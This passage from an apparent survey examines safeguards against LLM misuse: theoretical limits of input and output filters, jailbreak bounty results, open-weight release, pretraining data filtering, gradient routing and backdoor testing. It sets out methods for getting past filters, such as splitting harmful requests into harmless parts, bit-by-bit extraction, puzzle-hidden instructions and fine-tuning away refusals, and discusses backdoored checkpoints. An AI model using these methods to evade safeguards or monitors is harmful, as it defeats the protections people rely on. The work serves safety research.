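Each part $e_i$ is harmless, and $S$ is the way the parts fit together. For example, a malicious program may consist of functions that ordinary programs also use. A filter that checks one conversation at a time has no basis for blocking any of these parts.

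The attack works only if the user knows $S$ or can find it out. A skilled programmer may know it, and then the model mainly saves work. A beginner who wants to grow a pathogen probably lacks the overall plan, and a request for that plan is the one a classifier is most likely to catch. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this condition but add that the model may sometimes supply the structure.

They also describe an extreme case in which the filter permits only two answers, such as yes and no. The user can then ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 16,000 questions. No filter that checks each answer separately could prevent this, but a log would show it clearly.

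They also argue that a filter can't rule out disguised answers. For any forbidden text $x$ and permitted text $y$ of similar length, some reversible rewriting turns $x$ into $y$. If the user may know how to reverse it, a filter that reads only $y$ can't rule out that $y$ is $x$ in disguise. The same is true of every permitted text, so a filter that must never let forbidden content through has to block everything.

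This proof assumes the attacker can use any rewriting. A rewriting that turns a poison recipe into a particular sentence about the weather is useful only to someone who already has the recipe. Encryption works on texts the user has never seen, but its output usually looks encrypted, and a filter can block unreadable text. An exchange classifier also receives the user's instructions for disguising the output. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this second result doesn't cover filters that combine input and output, and they don't consider filters that use the model's activations.

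### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Filters face another limit if they are much weaker than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve. A standard puzzle asks for

$$2^{2^t} \bmod N$$

The puzzle's answer is the remainder after dividing an enormous power of 2 by $N$, the product of two secret prime numbers. To solve it, a computer starts with 2 and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder each time. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the previous result. With $N = 7 \times 11 = 77$ and $t = 10$, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Dividing the exponent, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$ leaves a remainder of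 4, and $2^4 = 16$.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of a harmless-looking prompt. The model decodes the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

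The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is plausible but unproved. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and that the filter lets nearly all of them through. Finally, it assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model and lacks full access to the model's weights. The speed assumption is realistic, since few companies would pay for a filter as large as the model.

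The model in Ball and colleagues' proof is less realistic. It obeys instructions hidden in puzzles, which ordinary training doesn't teach a model to do, and they concede that this behaviour may seem contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use. A doctored checkpoint comes closest to the model in the proof, because an attacker who controls the training might be able to build in a secret code. In a related theorem, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient prompt filter, even one slower than the model, can recognise the attacker's prompts.

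Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, but only where harm is hard to recognise in the answer. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. The result applies better to prejudice and skilful sabotage than to weapon instructions, which an expert could recognise.

They conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe. This follows if "safe" means a guarantee against every attack on every model. But none of their theorems rules out a filter that makes attacks rare and difficult. Their argument about fast filters also doesn't apply to the linear probe, because the probe uses activations that the model computes as it processes the prompt.

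### How deployed classifiers have performed

Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find one method to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted a method as a serious break if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Safeguard | Serious breaks | Attempts | Real queries flagged | Computing cost, older system = 100 |
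|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older system) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system in the table protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no tester found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions. Its cost of 3.5 is a percentage of the older safeguard's cost. An earlier version of these classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the older safeguard in the table added about as much, the new one adds less than 1%.

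One break is too few for a reliable comparison. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds of testing. With much effort and automated tools, expert testers outside the bounty programme found methods that worked across the questions against the system in the third row.

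A classifier can flag few requests and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest. It then flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so 98% of its flags are mistakes.

Wider coverage interferes more with honest users. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch they intervened in just under 5% of sessions. An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (a method that works on most harmful requests in a field) in over 1,000 hours, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

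Within weeks, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned, a new classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". This shows that a developer can repair an outer layer quickly, but a block rate for a known technique is little evidence of how well the classifier will block the next one.

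Anthropic has since tried to make its safeguards less disruptive for honest users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% but kept them for fields such as virology and toxicology. In September Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, whose safeguards still blocked some harmless work. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened in tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the weaker model that takes over flagged requests, so that model needs good safeguards too.

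Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, and they don't describe the whole industry. In July, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates of up to 88%. The tests may explain part of the difference, since finding one method that works on most of eight questions is harder than getting a single answer.

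### The coding assistant, layer by layer

The table applies the six layers to the coding assistant that passed its security audit, assuming it can also run commands. The entries are judgements based on how each layer works.

| Layer | Memorised text | Dangerous knowledge | Bad habits and prejudices | Malicious characters | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Keeps outsiders from trying | Keeps outsiders from asking | No effect | Little effect | No effect if the trigger is in a file |
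| Input classifier | Catches crude attempts | Catches most requests in the subjects it covers | Nothing to catch | Catches some role-play jailbreaks | Misses unknown triggers |
| System prompt | Little effect | Little effect | Some improvement | Some improvement | Probably little effect |
| Output classifier or scanner | Catches exact copies and keys in a known format | Catches most answers in the subjects it covers | Catches some code flaws, misses prejudice | Catches open malice, misses subtly bad advice | Catches familiar malicious commands, misses plausible flaws |
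| Tool and network limits | Stop the agent from sending text to unlisted addresses | Stop attacks on unlisted systems, but not explanations | Stop invented packages, but not insecure code | Limit the damage | Stop downloads from unlisted servers, but not insecure code |
| Logging | Shows repeated attempts | Can connect separate requests | Shows patterns across many answers | Shows when behaviour changes | Helps investigators trace the cause |

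The safeguards around the model are best at catching dangerous knowledge, largely because developers have built classifiers for it. They are worst at catching a subtle flaw in otherwise good code, because the request is innocent, the user is honest, and the assistant has permission to write the file. The same flaw could come from a careless tutorial, a malicious character or a planted trigger, and none of these safeguards can reliably identify the source.

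### What an open-weight release removes

Whoever runs a model controls the safeguards around it. A customer who uses a model through an API can't switch off the developer's classifiers, but someone who downloads the weights can remove such filters, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA warned in 2024. They can also write a new system prompt and keep no logs. The developer never receives their requests, so it can't connect suspicious ones or ban the user's account.

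A company that runs an open-weight model for its staff can rebuild these layers by adding a classifier such as *HaloGuard 1.0*, training a probe on the model's activations, and using the same allow-lists as with any other model. These layers protect the company from much of what its own copy might do, but they don't protect anyone from a stranger who downloads the same model to misuse it.

Such a stranger faces only the model's own refusals, which are often weak. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), attacks over several turns succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time against open-weight models, two to ten times as often as single prompts. Those models, which included Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, are now old. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that newer ones have come close to the best closed models in ability but not in safety, and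 that the Chinese developer Z.ai published no safety framework for its model GLM-5.2.

Websites that host weights and companies that rent out computing power can still refuse to host or run a dangerous model. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the large American cloud providers, which would make such models unattractive to ordinary companies, but it concedes that US law can't easily reach facilities abroad. A ban also does little to stop someone who already has a copy and the hardware to run it. The only safeguards left in that case are those in the weights, and fine-tuning can usually undo the ones that developers add after pretraining.

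## Keeping harmful knowledge out during pretraining

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights by removing the relevant text before training starts. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject, which takes more work than restoring knowledge that was only suppressed.

### Keywords first, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built the most fully documented filter of this kind for *Deep Ignorance*. It targets the biology that WMDP tests, which stands in for weapons knowledge. They started from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected, and had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out the key terms. The result was a list of about 6,000 terms. The filter then works in three steps:

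1. A program searches every document for the listed terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this point.
2. A small language model, ModernBERT-Large, reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that it contains the unwanted knowledge. The researchers had trained this classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, including ordinary biology papers, so that it could learn the difference.
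3. The program deletes the documents that score above a threshold and returns the others to the training data.

The keyword search needs very little computing power and leaves less than a tenth of the text for the classifier to check. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training a model.

The researchers used the classifier only in their weak filter, and only for the final stage of training, which is shorter and uses selected, more technical text. Their strong filter deletes every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The weak filter treats the pretraining data in the same way, but in the final stage the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents flagged by keywords, which reduced the deletions to 4.96%. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the whole collection had more than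 400 million documents, so the strong filter must have deleted over 30 million. Many of these were probably harmless, such as news reports about food poisoning.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using filtered data for some and unfiltered data for others. They repeated some of the remaining text in the filtered data so that all models trained on the same amount, which means any difference between the models should come from the choice of data.

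### What the filtered models did not know

Models can answer some WMDP questions correctly without the knowledge the questions are meant to test. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer separately.

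The filtered models scored at chance on the second test. They also scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions, although circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, gave slightly lower scores. Filtering did little harm to abilities outside biology, but the strong filter slightly lowered scores on the general knowledge test MMLU, so O'Brien and colleagues prefer the weak filter.

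The unfiltered model was also weak in biology. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, whereas Zephyr-7B, a model of similar size, scored 65.5% in 2024. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep harmful knowledge out of a weak model. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology that remains in the training data. Rathi and Radford also warn that large models may learn from a few examples the filter misses.

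O'Brien and colleagues then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the WMDP papers for two passes, or about 10,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but ended noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a small part of this training.

Even without an attack, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could disable a safeguard like circuit breaking without noticing. Fine-tuning can't restore knowledge that is missing from both the model and the documents.

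The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models false information, in addition to withholding harmful knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with false information and added the results to the final stage of training. This failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that unconnected falsehoods don't form a coherent false belief.

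### A third of a small amount

Anthropic tested filtering on a broader target: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that a classifier scored every document for harmfulness and the researchers removed those above a threshold. The filtered model's accuracy on WMDP questions was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered one. The researchers call this a relative reduction of 33%, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing gives:

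$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The filtered model got about three more questions wrong in every hundred than the unfiltered model, which already knew little. Two thirds of that knowledge remained after filtering. The researchers had chosen a threshold that caused no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code, prose or mathematics, so a stricter filter might have removed more harmful knowledge at the expense of these other abilities.

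Their comparison of classifiers shows that a developer can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to train a model on the filtered data to see whether the filter works. They tested the classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag, did best, with a score of 0.96 on a measure where 1 means no errors. A much smaller classifier trained on examples scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used it to check what the small classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Real web pages differ from documents that a model writes for a test, which may explain why the filter worked worse than its test scores suggested.

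Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what their filter removed.

### Deleting tokens instead of documents

Dangerous and harmless text often appear in the same document. A history of a war may include one paragraph on how a poison works, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the entire history. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens. They tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology.

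The researchers first needed labels for individual tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into interpretable features, to find 600 features that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the label covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the pretraining data.

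They compared two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but training does not reward it for predicting them. If $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, training in effect minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The medical tokens still appear among the preceding tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, so the model can learn something about them when they help it predict the rest of the page. Removal also replaces each medical token with a "hidden" marker. The model then never receives the token, but it has to learn from text with gaps.

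Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 as much computing power as a model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 as much as one trained with document filtering. Both effects grew with model size. The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because the models they trained span only about two orders of magnitude in computing power, so they must have extended the trend well below their smallest model.

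The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about health, one model trained on token-filtered data replied that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no visible effect on subjects less related to medicine.

Rathi and Radford separately measured how much training an attacker would need, which can't be inferred from the slowdown. They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. The attack needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as it did after RMU, an unlearning method from the makers of WMDP. It needed 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after removal. Document filtering's advantage is much smaller here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it was more than tenfold.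 The two studies used different subjects, filters and attacks, so neither ratio should be treated as a constant.

### What 10,000 steps cost

Anyone with the right data can run 10,000 steps of fine-tuning for less than $100, so resisting that many steps is weaker protection than it sounds. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens per step, or 305 million tokens in total. Pretraining had used 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many.

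*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, estimates that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The estimate assumes that this covers all four of their runs, so one run takes close to 10 hours on a single chip, at $5 an hour. If each run took the full 17 hours on both chips, the price would be $170, which would hardly change the conclusion.

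Both figures are correct. The 10,000 steps show that filtering lasts far longer than safeguards like circuit breaking, and the price shows that those safeguards cost almost nothing to undo. Maiwald and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that the attack would reverse the filter, because the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after the attack. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can nearly always run 10,000.

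Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own attacks on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters, and these models learn to fill in hidden letters. The trained models can help predict what a mutation does to a protein, which is useful for designing medicines but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and left all viral proteins out of the training data for some of them.

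Filtering made the largest model worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while its predictions for other proteins stayed the same. But most of the decline was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance almost completely. For the largest model, the most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Going from 650 million to 3 billion weights raised the cost by a factor of three to six, and the researchers think cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

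This seems doubtful for language models, at least if an attacker needs a similar amount of text. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI, uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token. Training it on 305 million tokens would take only about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, although the attacker would need many more chips to hold the model. A larger filtered model might also need more text, as happened with the proteins.

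The price doesn't include the data or expertise an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues already had a collection of papers on the right subjects. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they estimate that an attacker might have to find experts and spend tens of thousands of dollars to build something similar. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. Collecting data is hardly an obstacle for proteins, because most of the sequences are in public databases.

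For published biology, the obstacle may also be smaller than the estimate suggests. An attacker could find the relevant documents with the same filter that developers use to delete them. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text they had removed, but anyone can search a public web crawl with a similar list of keywords. Maiwald and colleagues add that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model, but this is probably becoming less of a barrier because coding agents can now do much of the work.

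Filtering an open-weight model's pretraining data therefore stops people who would download the model and ask it for harmful information, and people who could remove its refusals but lack the data to teach it what was filtered out. It would only slightly slow a well-funded group.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right summary.

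This matters because agents can search the web and read what they find. It matters less when a search finds the information easily, since an attacker could then find and read the paper without a model. A model still helps if it can explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine several papers into a plan. The experiment didn't test these abilities, because each question could be answered from a single summary.

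Circuit breaking partly closes this gap. When the researchers applied it to the filtered models, the models no longer answered correctly even with the summary in the prompt. The combination was also more resistant than filtering alone to prompts that contain worked examples. But every combination the researchers tried failed when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

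For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. A company could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database that the model can search only for approved customers. The company could then correct or withdraw the database without retraining the model.

### Harmless science that gets lost

With any filter, catching more of the dangerous text means deleting more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents on its target subject, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are on that subject, so more than half of its deletions are mistakes.

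This loss barely affects scores on standard tests, which cover school and university subjects found in thousands of other documents. But a specialist in vaccine design may need a method that appears in only a few of the deleted papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that losing so much text may affect a model in ways benchmarks don't show, and they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

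Better classifiers can't separate useful text from dangerous text when the same sentence is both. Like Li and colleagues, who proposed the same split for unlearning, Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing text later without starting again. Adding it would still be expensive for an attacker.

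Mistakes in the other direction also weaken filtering. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, because it deletes nearly all the dangerous text while leaving some of the harmless text. A large enough model can learn the other subjects from the remaining text, though it does somewhat worse at everything.

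### Subjects and behaviours

Filtering works better for a subject such as virology than for a behaviour such as rudeness. Detailed knowledge of how to grow a virus comes from a small, recognisable part of the training data. Insults, threats and bad advice appear throughout the data, and a model can combine ordinary words into insults it was never trained on.

Experiments with toxic (abusive or hateful) text support this distinction. Rathi and Radford cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that training on less toxic data made it harder to teach a model to respond properly to toxic requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite similar results from Maini and colleagues, whose filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked some of Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. The usual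 explanation is that a model has to know what abuse looks like to avoid it.

If the same were true of dangerous knowledge, filtering would make a model harder to control in the field where control matters most. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. After token removal, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and other questions hardly more often. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Loss masking was in between, with slightly fewer medical refusals than the unfiltered model.

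Rathi and Radford attribute the difference from the toxicity studies to what the model has to recognise. A model that has never seen medical words can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words, whereas recognising an insult depends on how familiar words are used. They also measured a drawback of this unfamiliarity. Their filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and discuss the other.

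O'Brien and colleagues suspect the same division. They think filtering can build lasting safeguards against precise knowledge, but that for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, a model may need to see bad examples. The evidence comes from a few studies of small models, and only Rathi and Radford tested refusals directly.

This distinction helps predict how well filtering works against other harmful patterns a model can learn. Unsafe database commands occur in otherwise good tutorials on every kind of program, so no list of keywords separates them from the code a model needs. Malicious characters are similarly spread throughout fiction and history. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI systems, the model's choices improved less than when they added good examples. People also can't design a filter for a planted trigger they don't know about.

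### Training knowledge into removable parts

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the dangerous text in the training data but controls which weights it changes. Normally, training computes a list of changes, called the gradient, after each batch of text and applies it to every weight. In gradient routing, the developer reserves some weights for the dangerous subject and deletes them when training ends.

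Shilov and colleagues developed a version with one rule for each kind of text:

- If a document carries the label "dangerous", the whole model reads it, but training adjusts only the reserved weights.
- If a document carries the label "safe", training sets the reserved weights to zero while the model reads it, so the other weights learn to manage without them.
- If a document has no label, training proceeds normally and can adjust every weight.

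Gradient routing's main advantage over filtering appears when the labels are incomplete. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as usual. In gradient routing, the reserved weights already specialise in the subject, so most of the learning from an unlabelled document on that subject also ends up there. Deleting the reserved weights then removes this learning along with what the model learned from labelled documents.

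Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model had about as much Spanish ability as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These are tiny models, and a language is much easier to separate from other text than a branch of science.

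They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. They compared gradient routing with a weak filter, which deleted articles about biology, and a strict one, which also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
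|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |

So gradient routing was as durable as the strict filter, and it preserved more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. It needed about 5% more computing power than normal training to reach the same level of general knowledge. Step counts from different papers aren't comparable because their sizes differ. Each step here used about 260,000 biology tokens, roughly eight times the total tokens in a *Deep Ignorance* step.

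Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. The output of a layer's main processing block is then

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core, which is always on ($m_1 = 1$), and every other $E_i$ is the module for one subject. Setting $m_i$ to 0 switches that module off. With four modules, a single training run yields 16 combinations of active modules. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and the computer security module for a security firm. It could also delete all four modules before publishing the weights.

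The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. With complete labels, switching modules off worked about as well as training five filtered models and took a fifth of the training compute. Training a small adapter for each subject on top of a filtered model worked equally well, but performance generally fell when more than one adapter was active.

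The methods differed more when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measure what a model still knows by how much of its training an unfiltered model needs to predict the subject equally well. The figure was 60% for gradient routing and 85% for filtering, so gradient routing was clearly better. Its figure was still far from zero, partly because much of what a small model learns about any subject is general language, which it also picks up from other texts.

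In tests with models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, gradient routing removed about as much knowledge as filtering, and both removed more as the models grew. However, the attack in these tests was weak, using about half a million tokens for each subject, some 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives post-training, which adjusts weights throughout the model and could spread the knowledge again.

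Two papers from October 2026 apply gradient routing to models that are already pretrained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel sub-networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Further training on dangerous text changes only the router and a chosen set of experts. During training on general text, the router can't pick those experts, so the other experts learn to work without them, and the dangerous knowledge the other experts already hold should fade. The method doesn't change the parts that all tokens share, including the attention layers, so any dangerous knowledge there would presumably remain.

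*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to behaviour rather than knowledge. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flags examples of unwanted behaviour, and training directs what the model learns from them into an adapter that the developer later removes. The monitors in these experiments systematically missed some kinds of unwanted behaviour, as real ones would. The largest models had 8 billion weights in the reinforcement learning experiments and 32 billion in those that trained on example answers. If the approach holds up, it would help with the kind of pattern that filtering handles badly.

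### What developers disclose

Several large developers say they filter their pretraining data for safety, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, how, or with what effect. O'Brien and colleagues blame competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, since a detailed account of a filter also reveals what is in the data.

The account by Chen and colleagues is more informative than most, but it describes an experiment. They don't report the model's size, the share of documents the filter removed, or whether Anthropic's products use the filter. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 without safeguards implies that the model still learned a good deal of relevant knowledge in training, despite any filtering.

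Developers of some biological models have kept certain viral data out of training. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data of the genome model Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for the open version of the protein model ESM3 excludes a large set of viral proteins.

Reflection AI describes its safety filtering for Beam in one paragraph. The company removed duplicates, personal data, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and it plans to add detection of "individual harms". It doesn't mention a filter for weapons knowledge, although nobody can withdraw Beam's released weights. Reflection rates the model's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks as limited, but the rating is relative to similar open-weight models that people can already download. If those models contain the same hazardous knowledge,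 a new model can get this rating without any filter.

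## Testing a model and its data for harmful learned patterns

A common safety test sends a model a list of harmful requests and counts the refusals. This measures the model's willingness to answer, not its knowledge. A model that refuses every question about growing a pathogen may still have the answers in its weights, and a model that answers them all may get the biology wrong. The count is useful for a model behind an API, because users have to get past the refusals. It is less useful for an open-weight model, because anyone can easily train the refusals away.

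### Fine-tuning as a test

An evaluator can estimate what a model could do for an attacker by fine-tuning it as an attacker would. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. The researchers removed the larger model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with harmful requests. They also trained it on biology tasks related to creating a threat, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises, with access to the necessary tools.

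Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of capability in both fields. In biology it was at most slightly better than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. They are a lower bound on how capable the model could become in these fields, because someone with better data or a later training method can try again on the same weights.

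As in tests of unlearning, how fast the model improves is more informative than its final score. The cleanest comparison is with a model of the same design that was never trained on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues published filtered and unfiltered models that allow this comparison, but few developers would pay to train a second frontier model for it. In their 2026 study of protein models, Maiwald and colleagues reported the cost of restoring the missing ability, which is easier to compare with an attacker's budget than a test score is.

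Evaluators can also look for hidden knowledge inside the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. They tested public models that had been trained to unlearn knowledge of computer intrusion, and found that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

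### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Knowledge tests can mislead too. The longest-answer rule, which scores 46% instead of 25% on WMDP's biology questions, probably works because people who write such questions make the right answer more precise than the wrong ones. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and gets a share $g$ of the others right without knowing them, its score is

$$k + (1-k)\,g$$

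Zephyr-7B scored 65.5%. If it picked at random when it lacked the knowledge to answer ($g = 0.25$), it had the knowledge to answer 54% of the questions. If it instead picked the longest answer, and this worked as often as it does on the whole test ($g = 0.46$), the figure is only 36%. A model with none of the knowledge could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, and an evaluator who corrected only for random guessing would conclude that it had the knowledge to answer 28% of the questions.

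The two corrected tests by O'Brien and colleagues differ in how well they close this gap. Robust MCQA removes the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but it keeps the multiple-choice format, so clues that those models missed may remain. Verified Cloze scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options and pick the longest. "Verified" refers to a check that each question makes sense without its options, which rules out questions beginning "Which of the following".

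The corrections matter especially when the test includes fine-tuning. An evaluator who trains a model on multiple-choice questions may teach it the shortcut and mistake the higher score for hidden knowledge.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs in one prompt in ten million. The probability that at least one of a million randomly chosen test prompts contains it is

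$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

The tester would need about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger. A service that handles a billion prompts would receive it about 100 times.

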